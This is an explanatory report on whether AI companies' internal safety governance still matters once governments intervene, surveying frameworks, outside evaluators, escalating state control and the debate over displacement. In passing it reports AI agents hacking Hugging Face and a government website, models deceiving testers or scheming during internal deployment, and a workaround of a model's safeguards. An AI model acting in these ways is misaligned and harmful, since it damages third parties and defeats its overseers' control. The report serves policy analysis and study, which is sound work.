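# Does AI companies' own safety governance matter if governments will step in?

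## What AI companies promise, what governments can do, and what is in dispute

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies still make most decisions about their models themselves, including how to train them, which dangers to test for, how to protect them from theft, and when to release them. Lab governance is the set of rules, bodies and processes inside a company that produce those decisions. It includes safety commitments, which are public promises by a company about its own conduct. These commitments are legally binding only where a statute or contract makes them so, and otherwise the company can change them.

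Some critics think the people who work on or fund lab governance overestimate its value. These critics expect governments to take over the important decisions once AI becomes dangerous enough, so that companies' internal rules no longer affect them. Some who disagree expect companies to keep making the crucial decisions because AI will advance faster than governments can react. Others think governments will step in but will copy company practices into law. People also disagree about who should be responsible, regardless of what is likely to happen.

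### The four parts of lab governance

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Separately, it says it thinks every developer should argue convincingly that neither use nor theft of such a model will make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

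Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and binds itself only to the former. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations, because if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might set the pace. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 version of the policy promised a pause in development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but is no longer obliged to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came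 close to a critical threshold for cyberattack.

Board and ownership structures determine who can overrule the executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect members of its board. In April 2026 the company gave the trust a larger role in checking its Risk Reports, the published assessments of how dangerous its models are. The trust can now request an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers the company picks, and the company must brief it regularly, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). None of these changes lets the trustees veto a release. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,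 and a listing would add a large new group of owners with an interest in returns.

Whether a lab's safety governance works depends on its internal testing and release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. It matters because a model can write code, run experiments or do damage long before any customer sees it. During research, OpenAI's main precaution is to keep models in sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitors behaviour. Once the public has access, it also guards against misuse.

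In late November 2026, Anthropic decided to postpone pre-training its next model, the first long stage of training, from November to January. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the delay and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to help develop its successors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay a real disadvantage because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

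Such decisions are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Anthropic aimed to find flaws in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports reaching that goal in October with an automated system. Anthropic ran the comparison and graded the result itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a more demanding standard, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It describes full "safety cases" of the kind used in other safety-critical industries as an aspiration.

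Outside evaluators exist because few people trust a company's own account of its safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report on it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. A less trusted evaluator such as SecureBio, which is reviewing the weapons chapter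 of a Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was much narrower than the "employee-like" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September, and that it excluded the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

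Both companies choose their own evaluators, which is a standing objection to calling those evaluators independent. Both also link these programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact they signed with the US government in September 2026. So even in these programmes, a company's own rules are not clearly separate from the government's requests.

### A ladder of government intervention

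Government intervention here means any state action that changes what an AI company may or must do, from requiring a reporting form to nationalization. An argument about whether governments "will step in" therefore can't be resolved until the parties say how much intervention they mean. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an escalation in four stages, in which the state gains visibility, then a say over permission, then a role in operations, and finally ownership. This report uses five stages because testing a model is different enough from having the power to block it to be counted separately. The precedents below are American and, except for the one for ownership, concern AI companies directly.

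1. Reporting and inspection. Officials learn what a company is doing, and the company goes on deciding. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.
2. Testing before release. Government experts try out a model before the public gets it, but the company still chooses whether to release it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel for this, and its drafters expressly rejected licensing.
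3. Licensing, or a power to block. The company needs permission to proceed, or officials can stop it. In 2026 the government had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model temporarily restricted, citing a method of getting around the model's safeguards.
4. Direction of operations, through contracts or emergency law. Officials shape what the company builds and whom it serves. Anthropic had put two uses of its models off limits to the military, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly pushed back.
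5. Ownership. The state holds shares in the company or takes it over. The Trump administration has bought into the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies.

These are only partial precedents for the stronger forms of intervention. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the agency has standing authority, a procedure and a staff for doing so. In the Fable 5 case, by the Cairo Review's account, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised a process. The Pentagon dispute was between a customer and a supplier, whereas the War Industries Board steered American factories in the First World War. The government's stake in Intel is also smaller than the majority stake it held in General Motors after the 2009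 bankruptcy. A single restriction on one model shows that officials are willing to intervene, but not that they have the means to do so routinely.

Interventions on the same rung can also cover different company decisions. An agency that licenses public releases may have no authority over internal deployment, in which case a company could keep its most capable model for its own research and never apply for a license. Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Mathur describes them, would close that gap by letting regulators block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release. How much of a company's lab governance remains in place after an intervention therefore depends on which of its decisions the intervention covers.

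Some people expect the state to take most of these steps without taking ownership of the companies. They call this soft nationalization, meaning growing state control through contracts, rules and pressure. The Cairo Review argues that this is already under way in the United States and regards outright seizure as an option for a crisis. People disagree about whether the process will go far enough to make the companies' own rules irrelevant.

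### Timelines and takeoff speed

Much of the disagreement is about how many years governments have to prepare. That depends partly on when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as the ability to do all the research at an AI company. Estimates of when this will happen are called timelines.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months and a slow one many years, so takeoff speed affects how long a government has to react once the danger is clear.

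There is no agreed way to detect a takeoff, but Anthropic's policy includes one of the few attempts at a measurable trigger. The company will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. The earlier rate is the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If computing power grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because that need not double the rate of progress. Still, people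 who fear a fast takeoff have in mind much more than a doubling. The test might catch the start of a takeoff, but it would not show how fast the rest would go.

### Three meanings of "overestimated"

Someone who calls lab governance overestimated may mean that it has little effect on outcomes. On that view, a company would have released much the same models with much the same safeguards if it had never written a framework or appointed a trustee. This is hard to check because nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without its rules. Thezvi, for example, credits Anthropic with several sacrifices for safety but suspects that other considerations forced it to make some of them, in ways the public could not see.

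A rule can change what a company does and still leave the danger about the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but that the best practice Anthropic aims for is still badly inadequate for what is coming. The two could therefore agree on how a company behaved and still disagree about whether it helped.

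The complaint may instead be that lab governance changes outcomes less than the same effort spent on public policy would. This could be true even if lab governance works rather well, because a law can cover every company rather than just one. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer. But the comparison requires estimating the effects of both kinds of work, including the chance that the policy work produces no law or a poor one.

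Another possible reading is that lab governance is useful now, but its effect will soon decay because of displacement, in which the state takes over a decision and the company's own process no longer affects the result. How much this matters depends on carry-over, the share of the effect that lasts after the state has intervened.

These claims support one another less than people assume. No one can consistently say both that lab governance is useless and that it will soon become obsolete, because rules that never had an effect cannot lose it. The claims also need different evidence. When a company drops a promise, that supports the view that promises change little, but it does not show whether the state will take over. A new licensing law is good evidence that the state is displacing company rules, whether or not those rules had worked.

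The relevant meaning depends on who is choosing. A donor with a fixed sum has to compare companies' safety governance with other uses of the money. Proof that a framework once stopped a bad release would not be enough for her to decide, because a grant to people drafting legislation might have done more.

For someone deciding where to work, decay is the bigger worry, since a career lasts longer than a version of a safety policy. Job-seekers also have some influence before they start. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Thezvi likes the mechanism but wonders whether candidates sometimes name a practice because it helps them fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much the practice matters in recruiting.

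Employees can influence an AI company's decisions now, so they care most about how its internal process works and whether it changes any of those decisions. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of its policy, and in 2026 it added a way to ask informal questions. At OpenAI, an employee who is not on the approved list can contact the evaluators from Apollo Research, but Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation.

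Legislators help decide whether government rules will displace companies' own. They most need to know whether voluntary rules restrain companies when restraint is expensive. If so, legislators can write the better rules into law and extend them to every developer. Otherwise, copying the rules into law will achieve little without added enforcement. Legislators also have to consider what a new law would remove. A leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that thezvi did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, despite thinking parts of it were stronger than a rival proposal.

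## The case that company commitments are overvalued

People who value lab governance mostly hope that it will shape what companies do with systems far more capable than today's. If governments have taken over the important decisions by then, that hope is misplaced, however sincerely the companies meant their promises. This is the displacement argument, and in its strongest form it has five premises:

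1. Advanced AI will visibly affect national security and the economy.
2. States do not leave decisions of that weight to private firms.
3. States have the means to take those decisions over.
4. They will do so before the most dangerous systems exist.
5. Once the state has taken over a decision, the outcome no longer depends on the company's own process.

If all five are true, a company's process will have no effect on decisions about the most dangerous systems, and anyone who funds or joins lab governance to influence those decisions overvalues it. Company rules may still do some good before governments step in, such as when a filter keeps a customer from getting help with a weapon this year.

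Several writers have argued for parts of this. Most of them were discussing something else, and few have said anything about companies' internal rules.

### Will governments notice in time?

Many people who worry about AI used to assume that governments would hardly react to it. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who later co-founded an AI startup, argued against this belief in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023). He calls it the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the view that society will put no substantial safety rules on AI unless a small community of worried people somehow changes the course of events.

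In a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, AI causes a series of worsening accidents, including one in which a virus designed with an AI model kills about 1,000 people. The public forgets each accident as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written about how people respond to large risks, found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas these deaths would come from a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

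Barnett thinks the events of 2023 showed that Schubert was right. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held hearings, and leading scientists signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. AI had barely affected the economy then, so Barnett expects rules to become stricter and broader as its effects grow.

The older assumption had a rationale. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, pictured a small team in a basement that finds a few key insights and sets off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself. He expected it to take weeks or hours, which would give governments nothing to react to until it was over. Barnett thinks this picture, taken literally, is now very unlikely. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied under the essay that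 the basement stood for how few insights the builders might need and was never a prediction about who they would be. If they are right, even a large and closely watched company could take the world by surprise.

Barnett attached numbers to his view. He gave a probability of 60 to 90% that the United States will adopt rules before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception here means that a model hides its real aims from the people testing it. The rules could require developers to do one or more of the following:

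- run the model in a simulated world and watch what it does,
- disturb its internal parameters and then question it, much as one might question a drunk person,
- have a separate model judge whether it is lying,
- examine its internal workings for hidden motives,
- make many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

He raises the range to 75–94% if AI powerful enough to transform society arrives before 2035. He is forecasting which rules the country will adopt, and does not claim that any of these methods would reliably catch a deceptive model.

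One commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, arguing that the policies of 2023 did not "just happen", since people in AI safety had worked hard for them. If so, government intervention depends partly on these people's work, and they can't take it for granted when deciding where to put their effort. Another commenter tested this argument against China, where worries about catastrophic AI had less influence. China had nonetheless regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to test what their models produce. But the Chinese testing standard did not cover catastrophic risks. The comparison suggests that states will probably regulate AI whatever the safety community does, but it is much less clear that they will regulate the dangers that community has in mind.

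The argument also depends on how quickly governments regulate. A sceptic commenting on the essay pointed to tobacco and asbestos, which companies kept selling for decades before the law seriously restrained them. Barnett has since argued the reverse in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, writing that societies tend to overregulate new technologies and that he struggles to name one that is clearly underregulated today. Both can be right about tobacco and asbestos, since governments did eventually restrict them, but long after the harm began. These cases support the premise that states intervene but count against the premise that they do so in time.

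### What form would the control take?

In August 2024, the AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke predicted a "soft nationalization" in which the US government would add one form of control after another as its national security concerns grew. They listed thirteen groups of measures, many with American precedents. For example, the government could station officials inside the companies, require approval for large training runs, demand security clearances for researchers, or hold a special share with a veto over major decisions.

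They thought full public ownership was unlikely because of cost and politics. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and would not want to endanger that lead. The owners of several leading labs, such as Google and Microsoft, were each worth more than a trillion dollars and had built their AI work into the rest of their business, so seizing the labs would meet enormous legal and political resistance. The government could also probably get what it wanted for national security without owning them.

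Cheng and Katzke illustrated this with three invented crises. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with huge salaries, and the US government restricts where key researchers may travel and work. In another, set in 2029, China pulls ahead in autonomous drones, and the US government then puts its representatives on company boards and makes the companies devote substantial resources to military AI. The state buys a company outright only in the most extreme scenario, set in 2035, after a biotech startup finds a method that makes it easy to design targeted viruses. Cheng and Katzke did not claim that any of these scenarios was likely.

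Two months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more dramatic forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The project would then build superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the ironic quotation marks are his). He stressed that he was predicting what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it.

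His main evidence is that governments have moved suddenly before. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power took Covid seriously, but within weeks the United States had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took longer to start. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the committee set up in response did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941.

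This history is stronger evidence that the state will act than that it will act early. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full effort, even though the world was already at war. Aschenbrenner also treats the timing as open, and says that if the government steps in only at the very end, spies will already have stolen the companies' secrets and models. His forecast therefore allows for a period in which private companies run extremely dangerous systems under their own rules.

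Cheng and Katzke criticized Aschenbrenner's project as unrealistic, but they agree with him more than this suggests. Aschenbrenner says the project need not be literal nationalization and could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The important difference for lab governance is whether separate companies survive. If the leading companies merge into one national effort, none will have its own process for making decisions about the most advanced models. Under soft nationalization, each company keeps its staff, tests and release procedure, and works under growing government supervision.

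*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues, in reply to Aschenbrenner, that most military technologies don't resemble the atomic bomb in the way his analogy requires. If Washington wants to keep AGI from China, it has to find a difficult step that it can stop China from reproducing. The software that companies build around a model to extend its abilities is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at one startup built a good version in a few months. If the difficult step turns out to be making advanced chips, a government can guard it with export controls and leave the AI companies' own decisions alone. Aschenbrenner also forecast that the companies would merge and that Congress would supply trillions of dollars. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that neither had happened by May 2026, though some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2027 or 2028.

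### Could a company refuse?

Shortly before Cheng and Katzke published, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made a blunter case in *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that a state doesn't have to build AGI to control it, because the state has a monopoly on force. He thinks a few armed officials would only need to visit the company and tell it that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. If the company moved abroad, its new host state would send officials instead.

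He thinks politicians may well miss the danger until it is too late, but he counts on people who work in national security to see it, since their job is to look for shifts in military power. He thinks existing security law would probably be enough, and that Congress would quickly change it if it weren't. His legal evidence is thin, since he says he is no expert and had consulted a chatbot. But his argument depends more on how governments have acted in emergencies. In the Second World War, for example, the United States took on powers over industry.

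One reader objected that technology companies now also have power over politicians. They can influence elections through what they show voters, and they carry the messages of the officials who would have to plan a takeover in secret. Herd replied that this applies to Google and Meta, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which control no media. He also doubted that a takeover would need a secret agreement between the parties. His reply answers the objection for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have emphasized their safety commitments most, but not for some of their largest rivals.

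Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a similar view of the balance of power in *AGI and World Government*, which asks what kind of organisation could use AGI to become in effect a world government. Forethought considers a private company less likely to do this than a project led by one government or several, because the company's home government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can take control once the company is clearly becoming too powerful. But Forethought also says nobody can rule out an extremely fast intelligence explosion, which would leave the government less time to act.

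A July 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, used this to criticize people's career choices. It argued that many researchers join a company they regard as the good one, either to help it win the race or to have influence when it counts, but that winning would not be enough. If anyone else could build a dangerous system a month later, the winner would still have to stop every other developer in the world, a step known in the field as a pivotal act. According to the post, no company could do this without gaining control of every government, and governments would have no obvious reason to allow that.

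This is a strong objection to a plan in which one careful company wins and then secures the world by itself, because that plan either fails or requires something close to a coup. But someone can join a careful company for more modest reasons. The government may one day ask that company which systems are safe, or use its models, and it would then matter whether its staff had tested them honestly.

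Because the state has a monopoly on force, a government can credibly threaten to stop an AI company or demand a say in its decisions. But soldiers who can switch off a data centre can't tell from the outside whether a training run has produced a model that deceives its developers. To make the technical decisions itself, a government would also need people who understand them, and most of those people now work for the companies.

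### Who concludes that lab governance matters less

Aschenbrenner thinks the important question is whether the government project will be competent, and he calls almost all the other politics around AI companies and AI governance "a sideshow". He points out that special governance structures at AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days. He also argues that, whether or not the state takes over, a company's caution will have protected nobody if China or North Korea steals its model and runs it without the safeguards.

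His conclusion goes further than many critics of lab governance would want. He considers proposals to license frontier models or set safety standards a category error too, because he doubts that any ordinary regulator could keep up with an intelligence explosion. A donor who accepted his argument would have as little reason to fund the drafting of a licensing law as to fund work on a company's safety framework. She would instead fund plans for the government project, including its chain of command and the checks on its power.

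The LessWrong post comes close to the same conclusion about lab governance, at least for people who join a company to influence the final stage. Barnett concludes only that people should spend less effort on making regulation happen and more on making it good, and he mainly criticizes campaigns to raise public alarm. He fears hasty AI rules like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American law that banned ways around copy protection even where nobody infringed a copyright. Some critics say it discouraged cryptography research around the world.

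Barnett's argument must be extended before it supports a conclusion about company commitments. He asks people to work out which problems society will solve without them, and to work on the rest. If the law will require tests for deception anyway, a voluntary promise to run them adds little after the law takes effect. But this reasoning would discount only the promises that a good law would duplicate. Company work on problems that regulators overlook would become more valuable by comparison. Barnett names one problem he expects to stay neglected, which is that the values of AI systems may drift over the long term.

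Cheng and Katzke drew no conclusion about company commitments either. They wanted people to check their AI safety plans against realistic forms of state control, and said they were not recommending any of the measures they listed. Herd concludes that public and official attitudes to the risks of AGI may be critical, since officials will help decide how to keep it under control. Forethought's comparison is about which organisations could come to dominate the world. All three support the view that states can or will intervene, but none shows that a company's own rules stop mattering when that happens.

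### From intervention to irrelevance

The last step, from government intervention to company processes having no effect, needs its own argument, because most interventions short of ownership leave many decisions with the company. In a discussion of their forecast, one of the two soft nationalization researchers pointed out that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It might closely supervise cyberweapons and anything that could reach China, and largely ignore commercial uses. Government control could then override a company's rules on selling to the military but leave its rules on releasing a chatbot in effect.

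The state may also take over a decision without caring what the company's rule was meant to protect. Cheng and Katzke expected the US government not to slow AI development unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same. If officials decide how fast a company must build in order to compete with those rivals, and pay little attention to whether the models do what their developers intend, the company's promise to pause would have no effect. But its staff might be the only people testing for the danger that the promise addressed, and the quality of those tests could matter more than before.

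Even a complete government takeover would begin with what the companies had already made. Aschenbrenner's project needs researchers, who would bring their methods and habits to the secure site. *The US government may find it difficult to seize control* argues that what a company has trained into its AI could also outlast a takeover, and that the state may lack people able to check for it.

A simple calculation shows how much the displacement argument has to establish. Let *p* be the probability that the state takes over a given decision in time, and let *c* be the carry-over, the share of the company's effect that survives the takeover. If the company's process would otherwise have its full effect, the expected share that remains is

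(1 − *p*) + *p* × *c*.

Suppose a government takeover is 80% likely and a quarter of the effect of the company's process would survive it. The remaining share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Someone who had ignored governments would have overvalued the process by a factor of 2.5, which is a serious mistake. But the remaining 40% could still be worth pursuing. The share would fall to 5% only if a takeover were at least 95% likely, and at exactly 95%, none of the effect could survive it.

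These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured either quantity. Barnett's 60 to 90% can't serve as *p* because he estimated the chance of rules that require certain tests, which the state could adopt without taking over any release decisions. The formula also gives the company's process equal importance with and without a takeover. If AI advances too fast for the state to act, the company's decisions may matter far more than they would in calmer conditions, in which case the discount should be smaller.

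Testing for deception shows how hard it is to estimate the carry-over. When Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt, Habryka mentioned "any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment." An eval is a test of a model, and deceptive alignment means a model behaves well under testing because it is pursuing some other aim. Habryka granted that there would be regulation but doubted that it would reach the hardest part of the problem.

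Barnett replied that he was unsure what standard Habryka had in mind. He considered catching every deception, however small, a demanding standard, but thought a set of tests that usually catches the most dangerous kinds might be feasible. He expected officials to listen to experts and, because he thinks AI will improve gradually, to have years to learn from weaker models. If deception proves very hard to detect, he expected researchers to demonstrate this by building deceptive models, and regulators to tighten the rules in response.

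Commenters with more technical worries were not persuaded. One argued that researchers lack the tools to catch the most serious forms of deception, and that even the easy cases would require burdensome tests. The commenter added that people use "deception" to mean several different things, each of which may need its own test, so a law would have to be precise about what it was trying to prevent. Barnett's reply also depends on evidence building up over time, but a model that successfully deceives its testers gets a good result. Researchers can use models built to deceive to show that a test can be beaten, but not to find out whether a particular commercial model is beating it.

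Barnett's forecast could therefore come true without proving Habryka wrong. Congress might require tests for deception, and every company might pass them. Catching a deceptive model would then depend on how hard its developer had looked for deception beyond what the law required.

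## The case that companies will still make the decisions that matter most

The displacement argument depends on governments wanting to take over the most important safety decisions, knowing enough to make them, and having power over the companies involved. People who expect companies to stay in charge doubt at least one of these assumptions. If they are right, a company's internal rules, good or bad, will still determine what happens in some of the most dangerous cases.

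### Each side expects the other to act

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. An online companion to the book, *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, explains why they don't expect governments to prevent this by default. The policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry regularly tell them that regulation will fix the problem. Their worst example is Google's chief executive, who called the risk of extinction "actually pretty high" but argued that a higher risk makes humanity more likely to rally against it. A policy adviser told them that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not seem to believe the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence.

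If this is right, alarming news about AI can fail to make either officials or engineers act. Officials may assume that engineers are dealing with the danger, and engineers may assume that a law is coming. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and predates the interventions of 2026.

A government that is unwilling to regulate AI one year may be willing the next, as Australia shows. Its national AI plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails that the government had earlier proposed for high-risk AI. The plan set up a safety institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Eleven months later, the government promised to legislate, but only after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. Until then, Australia had no AI-specific law that would have restrained the company.

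Yudkowsky and Soares still do not trust the companies. They call it insane for a chief executive to race ahead with a technology that he thinks endangers everyone, and they look to governments for a remedy. Their argument supports only the prediction that companies will keep making the decisions. Someone who accepts that prediction could value lab governance because the companies are untrustworthy, or could decide that no internal rule will be enough and campaign for a treaty.

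Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes political will the basis for choosing a strategy. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) concerns the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each plan fits a different level of will, and each leaves a different amount to the company:

- Plan A needs a strong international agreement that largely ends the race and allows years of slower development. Governments set the pace, and companies do their safety work within it.
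- Plan B needs a US government that treats protecting American companies' lead as a top national security priority. That could buy a few years, but the companies would still do much of the work of making the models safe.
- Plan C needs a leading company that is willing to spend a lead of some months on safety, with little help from government. Almost everything depends on what that company decides.
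- Plan D is for a leading company that does not take the danger seriously in practice. A small group of worried employees does what it can with a small share of the computing power.

Governments do little under either Plan C or Plan D, so the two differ largely in lab governance. Under Plan C, unlike Plan D, the company has some way of turning its staff's worries into a delay. But Amodei regards even Anthropic's six-week postponement as a real disadvantage, which suggests that a willing company can't delay for long.

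Greenblatt's scheme suggests why someone unsure whether governments will act might still invest in company rules, which would matter most if governments didn't. A donor who thought Plan A likely would have much less reason to invest in them. We can't tell from the scheme how much political will there will be.

### Leung's case for company leadership

In a 2018 talk, the AI governance researcher Jade Leung argued that companies were better placed than states to lead in the early stages of governing AI. She granted that only states can pass laws and that they have an explicit mandate to provide public goods. But she thought governments lacked the in-house expertise to judge where an uncertain technology was heading, and so would either clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. Frontier companies employ the experts and see new results as they come in.

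She also thought states had too little reach. A government's authority mostly ends at its borders, but AI spreads around the world. Large technology companies already have international workforces, supply chains and customers, and are used to operating under many legal systems.

Leung assumed that companies pursued profit, and argued that this could push them towards safety even if they were not kind. Badly designed regulation is expensive, so a company has reason to do early what a regulator would otherwise force it to do. Customers and employees can also punish a company that offends them, and every company needs a functioning world in which to sell its products.

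The threat of a costly law gives companies a reason to behave well only if they believe someone might pass one. If officials are as passive as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, much of that incentive disappears, so it is hard to combine Leung's optimism about companies with deep pessimism about governments.

Her examples also don't all suggest that companies will keep control. Firms that make DNA to order did act first, as she says, by voluntarily screening their customers' orders, but the United States made screening official policy a couple of years after most of them had started.

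Leung added that companies would not be sufficient alone, since they can't legislate and often need an independent organisation to check their compliance. An audience member asked her about Google and Microsoft, which had responded differently to employees' objections to selling AI to the government. She replied that some companies plausibly care a lot about such questions, while others don't and can get away with it. This seriously limits her case, because one careless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful. Her point about knowledge is stronger, since a company can know more than the government whatever its motives.

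### What a company learns first

The size of this advantage changes over a model's life. During a training run, the developer can see the model's answers, its test scores and the actions it takes in its practice environments. Outsiders might notice that a data centre is using a lot of power, but they can't tell what the model is learning. Models now practise with tools that can reach the internet, so a model can do damage before anyone decides to use it.

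Even the developer may not notice what its AI agents are doing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI was unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh told SBS News (*'Literally terrifying'*) that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening.

After training, a company's staff can start using a model long before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, argues that companies will use the most advanced systems internally first, and that governance of this stage appears to be absent. One of its concerns is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Outsiders would have to be told how much the model speeds up the company's research, what access staff have given it, and whether they have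 caught it evading their controls, all of which the company learns first.

A safe public product would not remove the problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of release because a company that uses its best models for AI research shapes which products will exist and when. The paper found that American rules and bills target the right kinds of danger. California's SB 53, for example, covers the loss of human control over a frontier model. But the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear enough that a company could use a model throughout its operations and avoid the obligations entirely.

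Even if a government wrote Anthropic's threshold for automated research into law, it would still need the company's own figures on costs and the pace of its research to find out when the company had crossed that threshold.

The security of a model's weights is a partial exception. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The company holds the access logs, so it will usually see an attempted theft first, and it may tell nobody about an attempt that fails. But an intelligence agency watching a foreign government might learn of a successful theft that the company had missed.

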